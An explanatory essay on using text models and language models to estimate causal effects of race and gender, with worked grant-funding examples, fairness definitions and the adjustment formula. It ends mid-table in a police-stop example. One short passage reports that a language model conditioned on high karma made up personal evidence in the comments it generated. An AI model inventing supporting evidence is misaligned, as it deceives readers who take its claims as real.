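# Using Text Models Trained on Observational Data to Estimate Causal Effects of Race, Gender and Other Attributes

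## What does it mean to ask a text model a "what if" question?

A text model is a program that takes text, often with metadata such as a date, a place or the author's gender, and predicts an outcome or further text. Examples include large language models and small classifiers that predict a forum post's score from its wording. Nearly all text models learn from observational data, meaning records of what happened when nobody randomly assigned the factors being studied. Examples of such data are forum posts and their votes, careers and wages, and job applications and employers' replies.

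Researchers use text models to ask causal questions, including questions about protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, gender or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. They might ask whether an applicant would have got an interview under a different name, or how many votes a post would have drawn if its author had been a man. To find out, a researcher gives the model the same case twice with one attribute changed and compares the two predictions. Interpreting the difference takes more work, because a prediction learned from records reflects everything that went along with the attribute in those records, and the attribute itself may have caused only part of it.

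### The procedure

1. Fit a model to a dataset of cases with known outcomes, or pick a general language model and write a prompt.
2. Give the model a case, for example a grant proposal with the applicant's name on it, and note the prediction, say the probability of funding.
3. Change one attribute, leave the rest of the case alone, and note the new prediction.
4. Subtract one prediction from the other.
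5. Do the same for many cases and average the differences.

In symbols, with f for the model, Cᵢ for everything in case i apart from the attribute, and a and a′ for the attribute's two values, the result is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ f(Cᵢ, a) − f(Cᵢ, a′) ].

*CausaLM* (2020), an early method for explaining text classifiers, uses this average over a test set as its ground truth. The subtraction requires numbers, but a language model often returns free text. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore compares how the two answers behave on the task, allowing their wording to differ. It uses a reward model, a second model that gives each response a single quality score, as a practical substitute for judging that behaviour directly.

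The usual way to measure an effect is a randomized experiment, but for many questions nobody can run one. Researchers can't assign people to smoke to measure the effect on life expectancy, because smoking would endanger them (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020, *Text and Causal Inference*). They can't assign a person's gender or race either. They can randomize the name on a job application, but this can be expensive. One experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, cited in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Studies that only need people's reactions are cheaper, but according to *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), collecting human responses is still a major bottleneck, which is why researchers simulate respondents with language models. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using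 Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, recommend using simulated participants to choose which treatments to test on people. In three foreign-policy experiments, their simulations matched the direction of human responses but could get the size wrong.

### Potential outcomes

The standard definition of a causal effect compares two versions of the same case. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate it with an online forum whose users can put a female or a male icon on their profile. Posts with the female icon get fewer likes, and the forum's operators want to know whether the icon is the reason. Every post has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the number of likes it would get with the female icon, and Y(0), the number it would get with the male one. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between them over a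 stated population of posts:

ATE = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) ].

Each post carried only one icon, so the records contain only one of its two potential outcomes. We can use the average outcome of posts that carried the other icon to estimate the missing one only if the two groups of posts are otherwise comparable.

The raw gap in likes between posts with the female icon and posts with the male icon may differ from the icon's effect. Feder and colleagues suggest that users with the female icon might write more often about childbirth or menstruation, and that such posts might get fewer likes on this forum whoever writes them. The topic would then lower the likes of posts with the female icon even if readers ignored icons. In another of their scenarios, the male icon is the default, only experienced users bother to change it, and experienced users write better-liked posts. Experience would then raise the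 likes of posts with the female icon and could hide a real penalty. Experience is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the treatment (the icon) and the outcome (likes) and so creates an association between them that is not an effect. Because the raw gap can be too large or too small, a researcher cannot assume that it is an upper limit on the effect.

A mediator, unlike a confounder, is a variable that the attribute influences and that in turn affects the outcome. Suppose the female icon draws harassing replies, and the harassment discourages other readers from pressing "like". The harassment is then a mediator. Holding a confounder fixed removes an error, but holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect. A researcher can't tell the two apart from the data alone and needs to know how the forum works.

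Text complicates matters because topic and harassment are not already recorded as columns in a table. Schwitter, Bach and Klamm (2026) point out in *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology* that text can serve as outcome, treatment or control, and that in each case researchers must first extract the variable from the wording, which leaves room for discretion. Text models are attractive partly because they do this extraction themselves.

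### Seeing and setting

P(Y | A = a) is the distribution of the outcome among cases where the attribute has the value a. P(Y | do(A = a)) is the distribution that would result if someone intervened to give every case the value a. Keith and colleagues describe the first as filtering the population and the second as changing it by intervention. The two can differ if, for example, people in certain occupations smoke more and also die younger for reasons connected with the work. Smokers' recorded life expectancy will then be lower than life expectancy would be if everyone were made to smoke. In a randomized experiment the two distributions are the same, because the coin toss that assigns the treatment has no connection with occupation or anything else.

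Text models learn from observation, by predicting records in which attributes appear together with whatever usually accompanies them. *gwern's Shortform*, a series of notes by the pseudonymous writer gwern on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. The idea was to fine-tune a language model on the forum's posts and comments together with their karma, the score from readers' votes, and then to request high-karma comments as feedback on drafts. When a model was conditioned on karma in this way, its high-karma comments often cited strong evidence, such as a personal trial of the idea under discussion, but the evidence was invented. On the forum, good evidence leads to high karma, so a model given a high score fills in evidence that would explain it, even though setting the score cannot make that evidence true.

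### A worked example: grant applications

Suppose a funder receives 2,000 applications from men and 2,000 from women, each in either field X or field Y. (In formulas, Y still stands for the outcome, here funding.) Three quarters of the men's applications are in field X, and three quarters of the women's are in field Y.

| | Men: applications | Men: successes | Women: applications | Women: successes |
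|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field X | 1,500 | 600 (40%) | 500 | 185 (37%) |
| Field Y | 500 | 100 (20%) | 1,500 | 255 (17%) |
| Both fields | 2,000 | 700 (35%) | 2,000 | 440 (22%) |

Suppose also that within each field, men's and women's proposals are alike in everything that matters to reviewers except the applicant's name. Then a woman's name lowers the chance of funding by 3 percentage points in either field. The overall gap is 13 points. The other 10 points arise because men and women apply to the two fields in different proportions. The share of women's proposals that go to field X is 50 points lower than the share of men's, field X's funding rate is 20 points higher, and half of 20 is 10.

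If a model receives only the gender label, the best it can do is predict a 35% chance of funding for a man and 22% for a woman. Changing the label from "woman" to "man" therefore raises the prediction by 13 points, more than four times the effect of the name. The predictions are correct in the sense that 35% of men and 22% of women did get funding, but it is a mistake to read the difference between them as the effect of the name.

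If the input also includes the field, the model's predictions with the two names are 40% and 37% for a proposal in field X, and 20% and 17% for one in field Y. Changing the name moves the prediction by 3 points for every proposal, so the average change is also 3 points.

The same figures give the two probabilities from the previous section. Half of the 4,000 applications are in each field. If every application carried a man's name, the funder would accept half of 40% plus half of 20%, or 30%. If every application carried a woman's name, it would accept 27%, and neither rate appears in the funder's records. So P(Y | do(A = man)) is 30%, while P(Y | A = man) is 35%. For women, the two probabilities are 27% and 22%.

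To estimate the effect of the name, the researcher has to hold the field fixed, because the applicant's gender influences both the name and the choice of field. How being a woman affects an applicant's chances is a different question. If gender influences which field people choose, the field is a mediator, and the 10 points due to field are part of the effect. Researchers therefore distinguish a direct effect, here 3 points, from a total effect, here as much as 13.

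Data from real funders show similar patterns, but the numbers are messier. Physics Today's *Controversial Dutch study shows women continue to face gender bias in academia* describes a dispute over 2,823 Dutch applications from 2010 to 2012, in which 17.7% of men and 14.9% of women succeeded. Romy van der Lee and Naomi Ellemers of Leiden University interpreted the gap as bias. The statistician Casper Albers replied that the result did not hold up when broken down by discipline. He called it a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a gap between two groups shrinks, vanishes or reverses when they are compared within subgroups. Van der Lee and Ellemers had also found gender-exclusive language in the funder's documents, and a breakdown of success rates does not affect that finding.

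*Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* (James, Buelow and colleagues, 2024) looked at the same question in larger datasets. In 2019 data from mostly EU countries, 30.3% of men's applications and 27.0% of women's succeeded. Men in the most male-dominated disciplines had a success rate 2 percentage points higher than women in those disciplines, and 11 points higher than men and women in the most female-dominated disciplines. A model that received the applicant's gender without the discipline would attribute part of that 11-point gap to gender. James and colleagues make no causal claim, but they consider that reviewers may undervalue a discipline because many women work in it. If so, holding the discipline fixed would hide one of the ways in which gender matters.

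### Three readings of the same difference

When changing a name changes a model's prediction, the difference can be read as the name's effect on the model's output, as its effect on the human decisions the model imitates, or as a gap between groups. In the grant example, the difference is 13 points for the model that receives only the gender label. That is exactly equal to both the label's effect on the model's output and the gap between men's and women's success rates, but it is wrong by 10 points as an estimate of the name's effect on reviewers.

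The effect on the model's output is the easiest to estimate, because the researcher actually sets the attribute. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses the fact that a language model can process both versions of a case, so the researcher can observe both potential outcomes, which is never possible with people. However, *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that a researcher can change a patient's gender in a prompt by stating it outright or by swapping pronouns, and that the model's output may depend on the wording as well as the gender. The effect on the output is still the one that matters when the model itself makes the decision. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

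The model's response can differ from that of human decision-makers. Gao and colleagues built pairs of candidate profiles identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, matched them with about 6,000 real job postings, and prompted fourteen language models to answer yes or no to a phone interview. In the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, employers had favoured White names by 1.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured them by 2.12. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. A researcher using the 2023 model to estimate employers' behaviour would have come close, but one using any of those nine would have got the direction wrong. Gao and colleagues suspect that the models differ because developers changed the training they apply after a model has learned from raw text,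 which has no bearing on what employers do.

A model that treats groups equally is not necessarily accurate about the world either. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, imagine that social class unjustly affects schooling, which in turn affects job prospects. A model that predicts job prospects from work ethic alone would treat the classes equally, even though their actual prospects remained unequal.

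Finally, a difference between groups can lack any causal meaning. Traag and Waltman define "bias" as an unjustified direct causal effect, and stress that groups can differ without it. Men and women had equal success rates in data from eight funders and over 70,000 applicants, but Traag explains in *We found no gender differences in research funding rates* why the funders may still have been biased. If universities held women to a higher standard in hiring, the women they hired would be better qualified on average and should win more grants than men. Bias in funding could then lower women's success rate to match men's. Traag adds that we cannot tell from the data whether this happened. A text model trained on these records, without information about hiring or qualifications, could return a difference of zero whether or not the funders were biased.

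### Fitted models and prompted models

A fitted model learns from a particular dataset that the researcher has. Keith and colleagues list more than a dozen studies of this kind, including one on whether an author's perceived gender affects citations, given the article's content, and one on whether including a theorem affects a paper's acceptance. The researcher knows which cases and variables the dataset contains, can test predictions on held-out cases, and can argue about what is missing. The model's answer also applies to a particular place and time. The Dutch research council NWO took measures against gender bias in 2015, and *Gender effects in Dutch research funding*, by Albers and van der Molen, found strong evidence of a shift in favour of women in the first tier of its Talent Programme. A model fitted to that tier's earlier decisions would give an answer about a procedure that has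 since changed.

With a general language model, the researcher describes the case in a prompt and doesn't fit a model. The language model has learned from far more text than any one study could collect, but nobody can say which records lie behind a given answer. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on loans from the online platform LendingClub to estimate what lenders would have earned at other interest rates. When prompted to act as the borrower, GPT-3.5, by now an old model, predicted that 1.7% of loans would go bad. When prompted to act as a credit expert with the same information, it predicted 36.1%. The true figure was 12.3%. The most elaborate prompt explained 2.84% of the variation in returns, against 3.48% for a conventional fitted model, even though that prompt included a fitted model's predictions. Yang calls predictive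 accuracy "necessary, but not sufficient" for answering a what-if question, and takes the coherence of GPT's explanations as further support. That support is weak, because GPT can give a fluent explanation for a wrong number.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states formally that, without causal assumptions, even perfect knowledge of the observed frequencies does not determine what an intervention would do, and that correct assumptions do not guarantee a correct answer if the frequencies are wrong. A researcher with a fitted model can at least check the frequencies against the data, whereas a prompted model may lack both accurate frequencies and correct causal assumptions.

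Asking a text model a "what if" question is also less like an experiment than it may look. The researcher chooses the attribute and types it into the prompt, which feels like setting its value. But Lin and colleagues argue that the model continues the text as its training data would, so its answer follows P(Y | A = a) for whatever the prompt leaves open. Suppose a general model has learned the funder's records from the worked example. Asked about a woman's application with no field named, it will answer as though the application were probably in field Y, and give a figure near 22%. If the prompt says that the application is in field X, the answer moves to 37%. This accounts for the field, but every other detail that the prompt leaves out can still vary with the name.

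## What exactly is changed when a person's race or gender is changed?

A researcher can change "Mr" to "Ms" in a prompt and leave everything else in it the same, but nobody can do this to a person. People have a race and a gender from birth, and both influence their schooling, neighbourhood, choice of career and much of what later appears on an application. A treatment in the usual sense is something a person could either receive or not at a given moment, with the same past in both cases. Before claiming that a text model estimates "the effect of gender", a researcher needs to specify which change in the world the change in the text stands for.

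A rejected job applicant who suspects racial discrimination has the same problem. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) points out that her question is narrower than whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race. In that life she might never have applied. But it is hard to say exactly what her narrower question is.

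### Can an attribute be a cause?

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation", meaning that a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment, such as a fertilizer or a training course. He did not count race and gender as causes because they are attributes, and he held that a unit whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit". On this view, a statement that seems to make race a cause only describes an association between race and an outcome across a population.

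Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes another difficulty that statisticians raise. A person has a race from birth, so almost everything else on record about them came later and may result from it. If education is partly a result of race, an analyst who holds it fixed will misestimate the total effect of race.

Holland argued in *Causation and Race* (2003) that researchers should use race to study how the effects of real interventions differ between groups. In the grant example, his rule excludes asking how much being a woman lowers an applicant's chances, but a funder could still ask whether removing names from applications helps women more than men. A text model could help to answer that if its records include applications with and without names. The rule also allows researchers to ask how changing the gender given in an application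 affects the model's own output.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues against Holland's rule using one of Holland's own examples. Holland thought that a pupil's achievement in primary school could not cause the choice of secondary school, because it is hard to imagine achievement as a treatment. But achievement clearly affects which schools will admit the pupil. If the rule wrongly excludes achievement, it could also wrongly exclude race. Marcellesi then describes an experiment that would assign race at random by altering the genes of embryos and swapping the embryos between mothers. The experiment is unethical and beyond present technology, but Holland's rule allows for experiments that are impossible in practice. The economist James Heckman similarly accused Holland of confusing the definition of an effect with the ability to measure it.

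I find these replies convincing as far as they go, but they don't help the rejected applicant.

If a woman wants to know how her race or gender affected one decision, an experiment that changed it when she was an embryo would not isolate that effect, because it would change her whole life. Weinberger thinks the problem is often that there are too many possible interventions on race. A researcher could imagine changing someone's appearance, how other people see them, or the disparities in the society around them, and each change would have different effects.

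### What the decision-maker perceives

According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), researchers who cannot randomize race have to translate the experiments they can run into statements about discrimination. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) does this by defining the unit as the decision-maker, rather than the person being judged, and the treatment as the trait the decision-maker perceives. A reviewer can read a proposal under a man's name or a woman's, so both potential outcomes make sense.

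Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* places the natural start of the treatment at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. An analyst can safely hold fixed the facts settled before that moment, but later ones may already reflect the decision-maker's reaction.

Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a lawsuit against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina. An expert for the government analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate the effect of being Latino on what happened after a stop. The judge objected that the analysis left out, among other things, how drivers behaved towards the deputies. But a deputy sees that behaviour after seeing the driver, and a prejudiced deputy may provoke bad behaviour or exaggerate it in the record. Holding behaviour fixed could therefore hide some of the discrimination.

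In the grant example, applicants chose their fields before any reviewer read their names, so a researcher studying how reviewers react to the names can hold the field fixed. The reviewers wrote their comments after reading the names. If they write colder comments about women and the funder follows those comments, a text model given both the proposal and the comments may show no effect of the name.

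Kohler-Hausmann lists the assumptions this approach needs. The perceived trait must mean the same thing to every decision-maker, how they came to perceive it must not matter, and one decision must not depend on what other decision-makers perceived. The last assumption is less plausible when a funder has a fixed budget, because each award leaves less money for other applicants.

Marcellesi objects that the move to perceptions is ad hoc, since one could equally say that employers respond to perceived work experience. It is also unclear whose perception matters when a wage gap arises from the choices of many employers. Weinberger adds that perception cannot replace race everywhere in a causal model. Earlier discrimination may have kept a candidate from gaining qualifications, and the current employer's perception did not cause that.

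These objections limit the approach but don't rule out its main use. Perceived gender can be the right treatment for a question about reviewers, even though it cannot explain why men's and women's applications differ. It is also the treatment that swapping a name imitates most closely. Researchers can fit a model to records of what reviewers saw and decided, and use it to try to estimate the average effect of perceived gender on those reviewers' decisions.

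### Names and other parts of the bundle

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, some of which a researcher can change, such as names, dialects and neighbourhoods. On this view, a text model can estimate the effect of rewriting an essay in another dialect, or of giving an applicant a different address, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to be equal.

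Weinberger replies that this does not explain how experimenters choose the elements. In one experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with stereotypically Black or White names, which they chose using birth certificates and a survey. They rejected Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not perceive them as Black names, although the birth records showed that they were disproportionately African-American. The name mattered only as a signal of race. Weinberger compares this with testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can offer buyers a genuine painting labelled as a forgery. Similarly, the résumé experiment replaces the applicant's name with one they would plausibly have had if they were White, while the applicant remains Black.

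However, names also suggest things other than race and gender. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies, including one by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about social class, and others in which such names led to beliefs about criminal records. Names also hint at age and region. Replacing "Liam" with "Margaret" changes an applicant's gender, but it probably also makes them seem several decades older.

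The political scientists Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey call the missing condition information equivalence. Two versions of a case are information equivalent if they lead the reader to the same beliefs about everything except the attribute of interest. If a woman's name also makes reviewers think the applicant is older, the 3-point difference in the grant example mixes a reaction to gender with a reaction to age. A text model can learn the same associations from its training data, so replacing human readers with a model does not remove the problem. Matching names on the age and class they suggest helps, as does averaging over many names. Stating the applicant's age or class in the file is another remedy, but researchers disagree about what it achieves.

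### Can the rest of the file stay the same?

Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea of comparing the same person under two races, even when the comparison takes place only in a decision-maker's mind. She argues that race is a social construct, formed over centuries through slavery, segregation and immigration law, and that it consists largely of the meanings and unequal positions that people attach to the categories. If so, the same qualification can mean different things on two applications. Because American cities have neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods, for example, an employer may assume that a Black applicant's high-school diploma came from a worse school than a White applicant's. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly White school raises other assumptions, and she concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present the credential.

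Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to the usual notation, in which the outcome is Y(D, X), with D for perceived race and X for the rest of the file. Separating D from X implies that a researcher can change D and leave X alone. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two people, one Black and one White, were both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the Black person's presence there expected and the White person's surprising, so the two cases have the same location but differ in what it suggests to the prosecutor. Stating an applicant's class in a prompt could have a similar effect.

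Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that choosing what to match therefore involves a moral judgement about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and White arrestees at similar rates when the charges, the number of prior arrests and other details were the same. They took this as evidence that perceived race had a limited effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the finding is evidence against discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat people with the same number of prior arrests equally, even though Black people face a higher risk of arrest.

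Weinberger answers with Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society in which Non-Royals step off the pavement to make way for Royals, who wear purple capes. Kohler-Hausmann argues that a cape is not what makes someone a Royal. Weinberger agrees, but notes that putting a cape on a Non-Royal is still a good test of whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently. A person's claim of discrimination would also be weaker if the employer would have treated them the same way had they been of another race.

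Weinberger accepts that a comparison cannot always settle whether discrimination occurred. If an employer fires a man for being married to a man, the employer would have kept a woman married to a man, which suggests sex discrimination. But the employer would also have fired a woman married to a woman, which suggests that the man's sex made no difference. Choosing between these comparisons requires a view about what the ban on sex discrimination is meant to prevent.

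The two sides are closer than they appear. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that researchers leave the social and moral assumptions unstated, but they say explicitly that testing for discrimination is neither impossible nor misguided. A researcher who accepts their argument can still report how a text model's predicted decision changes when the name in a file is changed. To call that difference discrimination, the researcher must also defend the choice of what to hold fixed.

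### Direct and total effects

Part of the disagreement about what to hold fixed is a disagreement about which effect to measure. The direct effect of gender leaves out whatever passes through a mediator, and the total effect includes it. To write this down, let M(a) be the field an applicant would choose if their gender were a, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the outcome for an applicant whose gender is a but whose field is the one they would have chosen with gender a′. The direct effect of being a woman rather than a man is then

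E[ Y(woman, M(man)) − Y(man, M(man)) ],

and the total effect is

E[ Y(woman, M(woman)) − Y(man, M(man)) ].

If gender is the only reason why men and women choose different fields, the grant figures give these average success rates:

| | Fields as men choose them | Fields as women choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 35% | 25% |
| Woman's name | 32% | 22% |

The direct effect is the drop from 35% to 32%, and the total effect is the drop from 35% to 22%. The other 10 points are the indirect effect, which operates through the researcher's field. They count if the question is how being a woman affects a researcher's chances of success, but not if it is how reviewers treat women's proposals.

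The direct effect is 3 points for any mix of applications only because the penalty is the same in both fields. If the penalty for a woman's name were 5 points in field X and 1 point in field Y, the direct effect would be 4 points for applications spread across the fields as men's are, and 2 points for applications spread as women's are. A researcher who averages differences in a text model's output over a set of cases therefore needs to say which cases they used.

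The total effect can also be smaller than the gap between the groups. Suppose the men who apply are older on average, and older researchers more often work in field X for reasons unrelated to gender. If this accounts for 4 of the 10 points, the total effect of gender is 9 points. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) calls this part of the gap the spurious effect. A text model would then get the total effect wrong whether it was given only the gender label or the field as well.

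The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested that researchers avoid manipulating race and instead ask how large a health gap would remain if Black people had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood circumstances as White people. The equivalent for the funder is the success rate women would have if they applied to the two fields in the same proportions as men, which is 32%. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the other relationships would stay the same after such a large change, and the same doubt applies to the funder. If reviewers undervalue a field because many women work in it, as James and colleagues suspect, then moving many women into field X could lower its success rate.

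### Counterfactual fairness and permitted paths

A model is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would be the same had that person belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues formalized this in 2017. As *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* states the condition, with Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the observed context,

Pr( Ŷ(a) = o | Z = z, A = a ) = Pr( Ŷ(a′) = o | Z = z, A = a )

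for every outcome o. Both sides describe the same people. On the right, their attribute takes the other value, their unobserved background stays the same, and a causal diagram determines what else would have been different. Such a diagram consists of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects.

Suppose the funder uses a model that predicts success from the field alone, without the applicant's name. The best predictions from the records are 39% in field X and 18% in field Y. Suppose also that the diagram has an arrow from gender to field. A quarter of women's applications are in field X, compared with three quarters of men's. If every woman in field X would also have chosen it as a man, then two thirds of the women in field Y would have chosen X as men. A woman who applied in field Y would therefore have received an average prediction of about 32% as a man, instead of 18%, so the model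 is unfair to her even though it does not use gender.

Without the arrow, she would have been in field Y either way, so her prediction would stay at 18% and the model would be fair. The funder's records are the same in both cases, so whether the model is judged fair depends on the diagram the researcher assumes.

Prompt tests usually apply a different condition. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* changes only the demographic wording of a prompt, so the applicant's field would stay the same and the model that ignores names would pass. The paper requires consistent answers only where the attribute is irrelevant to a correct response. Its dataset has about 2,500 pairs of prompts, labeled for whether the attribute is relevant under a policy that the researchers developed with domain experts.

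Path-specific effects allow finer choices. The method of Okanović and colleagues lets the user of a language model decide which paths from a protected attribute to an outcome are acceptable. In their example, an analyst asks for stories about job applicants and accepts differences in salary that arise from education. The method keeps both paths from sex to salary that pass through education, one of which also passes through employment. It removes the direct path and the path through employment alone. In the grant example, accepting differences that arise from field would keep the 10 points and remove only the 3.

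These methods still face the dispute over what race is. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that the analyst still switches race at the top of a diagram and then keeps the effects that run along "fair" paths. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) adds that path-specific methods take the diagram as given. A later essay in Phenomenal World (2020) argues that people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which diagram to draw. It compares two diagrams of race and wages. One shows a person's position in a segmented labour market as a separate variable, and the other leaves it in the background, much as we say that a match caused a fire without mentioning oxygen. In the grant example, leaving field in the background would make the 10 points that run through it part of the direct effect.

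## When does a model's prediction equal a causal effect?

Once a researcher has decided what a changed name stands for and what to hold fixed, they still have to estimate the effect from records. For example, they might ask how the name on a grant proposal affects reviewers' decisions when the rest of the proposal stays the same. The funder has kept each proposal's text, some metadata, the applicant's name and the decision. A text model fitted to these records predicts the chance of funding under either name. The average difference between the two predictions equals the average treatment effect if the predictions are accurate and three assumptions hold: consistency, no unmeasured confounding and overlap. These assumptions concern how the records came about, and high accuracy on held-out cases does not establish any of them.

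### The adjustment formula

Let A be the name on the proposal, with 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, and let C be everything else in the record, meaning the text and the metadata. E[Y(a)] is the share of all proposals that the reviewers would fund if every proposal carried the name a. Nobody can observe this directly, but Feder and colleagues show how to rewrite it in terms of things that the records do contain:

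E[Y(a)] = E_C[ E[Y(a) | C] ] (line 1)

= E_C[ E[Y(a) | C, A = a] ] (line 2)

= E_C[ E[Y | C, A = a] ] (line 3)

Line 1 is arithmetic. The overall average is the average, over all texts, of the averages among proposals with the same text and metadata.

Line 2 uses the proposals that actually carried the name a to represent all proposals with the same content. This is valid if there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among proposals with the same content, those with women's names and those with men's names would have done equally well had they all carried the same name.

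Line 3 replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one. This is valid under consistency, the assumption that the recorded outcome of a proposal with the name a is its potential outcome Y(a). Lines 2 and 3 also need overlap, 0 < P(A = 1 | C) < 1, because an average over proposals with a man's name is undefined if there are no such proposals.

Subtracting the result for men's names from the result for women's names gives the adjustment formula:

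ATE = E_C[ E[Y | C, A = 1] − E[Y | C, A = 0] ].

A model that predicts accurately from C and A estimates the two inner averages, so we can estimate the result of this formula by giving the model every case twice, once with each value of A, and averaging the differences between its predictions. In the grant example, where C is the field, the formula gives the 3-point penalty calculated earlier. When C is a whole document instead of one of two fields, the model also has to compress it and may discard information the formula needs.

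### Consistency

Consistency fails when one label covers several treatments. Feder and colleagues imagine a forum whose female icon comes in red or blue. If the colour affects how many likes a post gets and nobody recorded the colour, a post has no single outcome "with the female icon". Names raise the same problem, because "a woman's name" covers both Margaret and Latoya. Reviewers may have learned nothing about gender from a proposal signed "M. Jansen", even if the funder's database lists the applicant as a woman.

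If the applications included photographs that are missing from the dataset, every woman's name came with a picture of a woman. Swapping the name in the model's input then estimates the effect of changing both the name and the picture, which may be larger than the effect of changing the name alone.

Consistency also fails if one case's treatment affects another case's outcome, as with the funder's fixed budget. Randomizing the names would not fix either problem. Feder and colleagues quote the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, who calls consistency a "matter of expert agreement".

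### What the decision-maker saw

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is plausible if the record holds everything the reviewers saw, but doubtful otherwise. Suppose the funder interviewed every applicant and kept no notes. In both fields, 60% of men and 40% of women interviewed well, and a good interview raised the chance of funding by 15 percentage points. Even if the reviewers ignored names, men's funding rate within each field would be 15 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 3 points higher than women's. A model fitted to the records would attribute those 3 points to the name.

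A missing factor can also hide discrimination, as experience could on the forum. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) simulated officers who arrest people and write reports, and prosecutors who read the reports and criminal records and decide whom to charge. The prosecutors were biased against Black people, but the arrested Black people were less likely to have been involved in crime, and the reports partly reflected this. When the analysis included the reports, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 94% to 96% of the datasets. Without them, it underestimated the bias in every setting, and the intervals contained the true effect in only 1% to 30% of the datasets.

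The analysis needed to include only what influenced the prosecutors, not everything that had led to an arrest. This is encouraging for text models, because some decisions are based on a written file. A funder that judges written proposals without interviews comes close to this, whereas a hiring manager who meets the candidates also has information that isn't in the file.

Text can also stand in for a confounder that nobody recorded as a variable. Keith and colleagues describe a study by Emre Kiciman and others that used the Twitter accounts of more than 63,000 college students to estimate the effects of drinking. The researchers had no demographic data, so they compared students whose earlier posts were similar. They found that drinking reduced mentions of studying and increased mentions of risky behaviour. The result depends on the earlier posts revealing everything that influences both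 drinking and studying. This is a strong assumption, since a student may never post about, for example, a family history of alcoholism.

### Text written too late

Adding more text can also make the estimate worse if the treatment affected that text. Keith and colleagues describe the backdoor criterion, which requires the variables held fixed to block every path that connects the treatment to the outcome through a common cause, and to include nothing that the treatment affects. Kiciman and his co-authors met the second requirement by using only posts from before the drinking.

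Suppose the researcher with the funder's records adds the applicants' online biographies, hoping to capture more confounders. Many of the biographies were written after the decision, and some mention the grant. When a biography lists the grant, the model will predict success under either name, so the difference between the predictions will shrink towards zero regardless of how the name affected the reviewers. If the texts are dated, the researcher can apply Greiner's rule about timing and exclude those written after the decision.

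Late text can also create associations between unrelated variables. Keith and colleagues use Judea Pearl's example of a college that gives scholarships only to students with unusual musical talent or high grades. Talent and grades are unrelated among all students, but a scholarship holder with no musical talent almost certainly has high grades. The scholarship is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. If biographies mention scholarships, a model that uses the biographies holds the collider fixed. Keith and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a researcher can adjust for the confounders in a text without also adjusting for its colliders.

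By the same rule, an arrest report is safe to hold fixed when studying the prosecutor who reads it before deciding on charges, but not when studying the officer who wrote it. Gaebler and colleagues stress that the study of the prosecutor remains valid even if the officer's report is biased, though it then measures only the bias the prosecutor adds.

### Cases that passed an earlier filter

Most records contain only cases that someone selected. Police files cover people whom officers stopped, reviewers' files may cover only proposals that passed a first screening, and a forum archive may lack posts that moderators deleted. If selection differed by group, the groups' remaining cases are no longer comparable.

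Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians in the same circumstances. In each group, 200 people are in a serious incident, and the officers stop all of them. Of the other 800 in each group, they stop 100 white and 400 minority people over minor matters. They use force in half of the serious stops and a tenth of the minor ones, regardless of race.

| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
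|---|---|---|
| Seen by officers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped, serious incident | 200 | 200 |
| Stopped, minor matter | 100 | 400 |
| Subjected to force | 110 | 140 |
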